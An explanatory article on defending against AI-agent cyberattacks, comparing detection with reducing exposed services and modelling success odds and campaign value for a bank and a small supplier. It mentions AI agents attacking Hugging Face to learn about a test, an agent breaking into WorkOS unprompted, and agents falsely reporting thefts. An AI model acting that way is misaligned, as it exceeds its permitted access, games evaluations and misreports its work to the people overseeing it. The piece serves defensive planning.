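Sharing carries a risk for the attacker too. If all the agents use the same stolen password, the company can shut them all out by changing it. The agents also need somewhere to exchange information, and an investigator who finds that place may discover the whole operation. For example, anyone who had read the OpenAI agents' message board on 10 July could have seen that Hugging Face was a target.

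### Attackers who are not deterred by cost

On 25 November 2026, Microsoft said that four groups linked to China and two linked to North Korea had adopted ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of these groups may be after money, but an intelligence service that wants a foreign ministry's plans can't settle for customer records from an easier target, and it may value those plans far above anything a criminal would pay.

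State groups may still care about what they lose when they are detected, as Fabian argues. Their use of ARTEX doesn't disprove this, because the tasks Microsoft lists, such as network scanning and password attacks, don't necessarily put their best tools at risk. They could use agents for that work and keep people in charge of the more delicate parts.

Detection can also stop attackers that it can't deter. Suppose a state runs 1,000 campaigns against the company with ten barriers and doesn't care what they cost. The state has a 72% chance of getting the records if the company notices 5% of failed attempts, but only a 2% chance if the company notices 10% and evicts the attacker and makes repairs promptly each time.

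A company can't rely on attackers to stop when their campaigns are no longer worthwhile, because some misjudge their chances of success and others don't consider them at all. The operator of the cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, but agents that report thefts that never happened could persuade an operator to keep going. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a test, and the agent that broke into WorkOS had no criminal behind it.

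### Detection or defensive minimalism

Mittelsteadt and colleagues at IAPS would put detection first, because barriers alone only delay an agent that learns from its failures.

If the defender never detects the attack, increasing the number of barriers from 10 to 20 adds only about 200 attempts, which might cost an agent's operator another $100.

Florian Roth would rather give attackers less to work on, which he calls "defensive minimalism". Obscurity no longer protects a system, because it is practical for agents to examine even past code changes and archived versions of a company's website. Roth wants companies to justify everything they keep, including every open port, software dependency and supplier connection, and he would withdraw some services entirely. He doesn't think this replaces basics such as faster patching, offline backups and phishing-resistant logins.

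Roth also points out that a company may need an hour to act on an alert. That delay has almost the same effect as never noticing if the agent needs only eight minutes. The argument for detection therefore depends on a fast response, which many organisations don't have.

Withdrawing a service also differs from adding a barrier, because an agent can try another password but can't keep trying a service that no longer exists. Suppose the company with ten barriers also has an old supplier portal that leads to the same records through only two. An agent that checks everything will find it. A campaign through the portal has a 26% chance of success and an expected value of about $263,000. Doubling the detection rate would cut that value to about $119,000, while closing the portal would bring it back to $1,260. If nobody monitors the portal, its detection rate may be close to zero, and buying better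 software for the rest of the network won't change that.

Two other sources favour prevention, though neither provides measurements. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), a security blog post, argues that cyberattacks have always been automated and that proactive defence works better than reacting with AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* presents a conceptual model in which attackers have a structural advantage and defenders do best by strengthening security boundaries, because they can't count on patching flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The model can clarify the argument, but a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget because its variables can't be measured directly.

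Minimalism is also limited, because a company can withdraw only the services it knows about and can do without. Staff need email and customers need to place orders, but an intruder with a stolen password can use the same services. The company deliberately leaves them open, so it still needs a way to notice misuse.

CISA's advice falls between the two positions. It tells organisations to reduce exposure, improve detection, and name people authorised to carry out containment measures that the organisation has approved and tested in advance. This answers much of Roth's objection about the hour's delay.

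Governments have a further reason to favour detection. An operator whose agents cost $100 can move on to the next company if one closes its portal, but if a company detects the attack and others learn how it worked, many potential victims can protect themselves. A single company has little reason to pay for protecting others, which supports IAPS's case for spending public money on detection.

### A large company and a small one

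A bank might have thousands of services and a security operations centre that works around the clock. It should withdraw neglected systems, but it will never finish, because its departments keep adding new systems and much of its business depends on being online. It probably also has many barriers around its most valuable data. In these conditions, a modest rise in the detection rate can make a very large difference, as in the example with ten barriers.

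That holds only if the bank can act on its alerts. The security chiefs at the Cloud Security Alliance briefing said that the hardest problems include approval chains that need human sign-off and purchasing rules that prevent companies from adopting a new defence within two to four weeks. If the bank takes an hour to approve a shutdown, it should shorten that delay before it buys more sensors. Once it can disconnect an account or server within a minute or two, IAPS's advice to put detection first makes sense for most of its next spending.

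A 20-person firm that makes valves for the pump company, by contrast, has no security team, and nobody would read an alert on a Saturday. Suppose its records are worth $50,000 to a criminal, and two barriers protect them. If the firm detected 5% of failed attempts, the average campaign would be worth about $13,000. Even if it noticed every failed attempt and evicted the agent immediately, one agent in 400 would break both barriers on its first try at each. The average campaign would then still be worth $125, which is enough to justify an attack that costs $100.

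Roth's approach is clearly better for this firm. The firm can close services it doesn't need, require a second login step that resists phishing, keep backups offline and move what remains to a provider that already has many barriers. The firm would need ten barriers at the same detection rate to bring the value of a campaign below $100, and it is unlikely to build those itself.

Fixed limits also help, because they work without anyone watching for alerts or deciding how to respond. In one intrusion that @IT describes, agents used a business application's own notification feature to send test emails to more than 1,300 staff. A cap on how many messages the application could send would have stopped most of those emails.

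Some detection is still worthwhile for the valve maker if it doesn't depend on the staff. Planting a fake password and automatically suspending any account used to try it costs very little. An outside monitoring service may be worth paying for if it has permission to disconnect machines, but one that only sends emails to an empty office will do little against a fast agent.

The valve maker's weaknesses can also affect its customers. The FBI warns that ARTEX can map trusted connections between organisations and use a weaker supplier to reach a more valuable network. The pump company might therefore help pay for the valve maker's security. Whether or not it does, it should limit what the valve maker's account can access.
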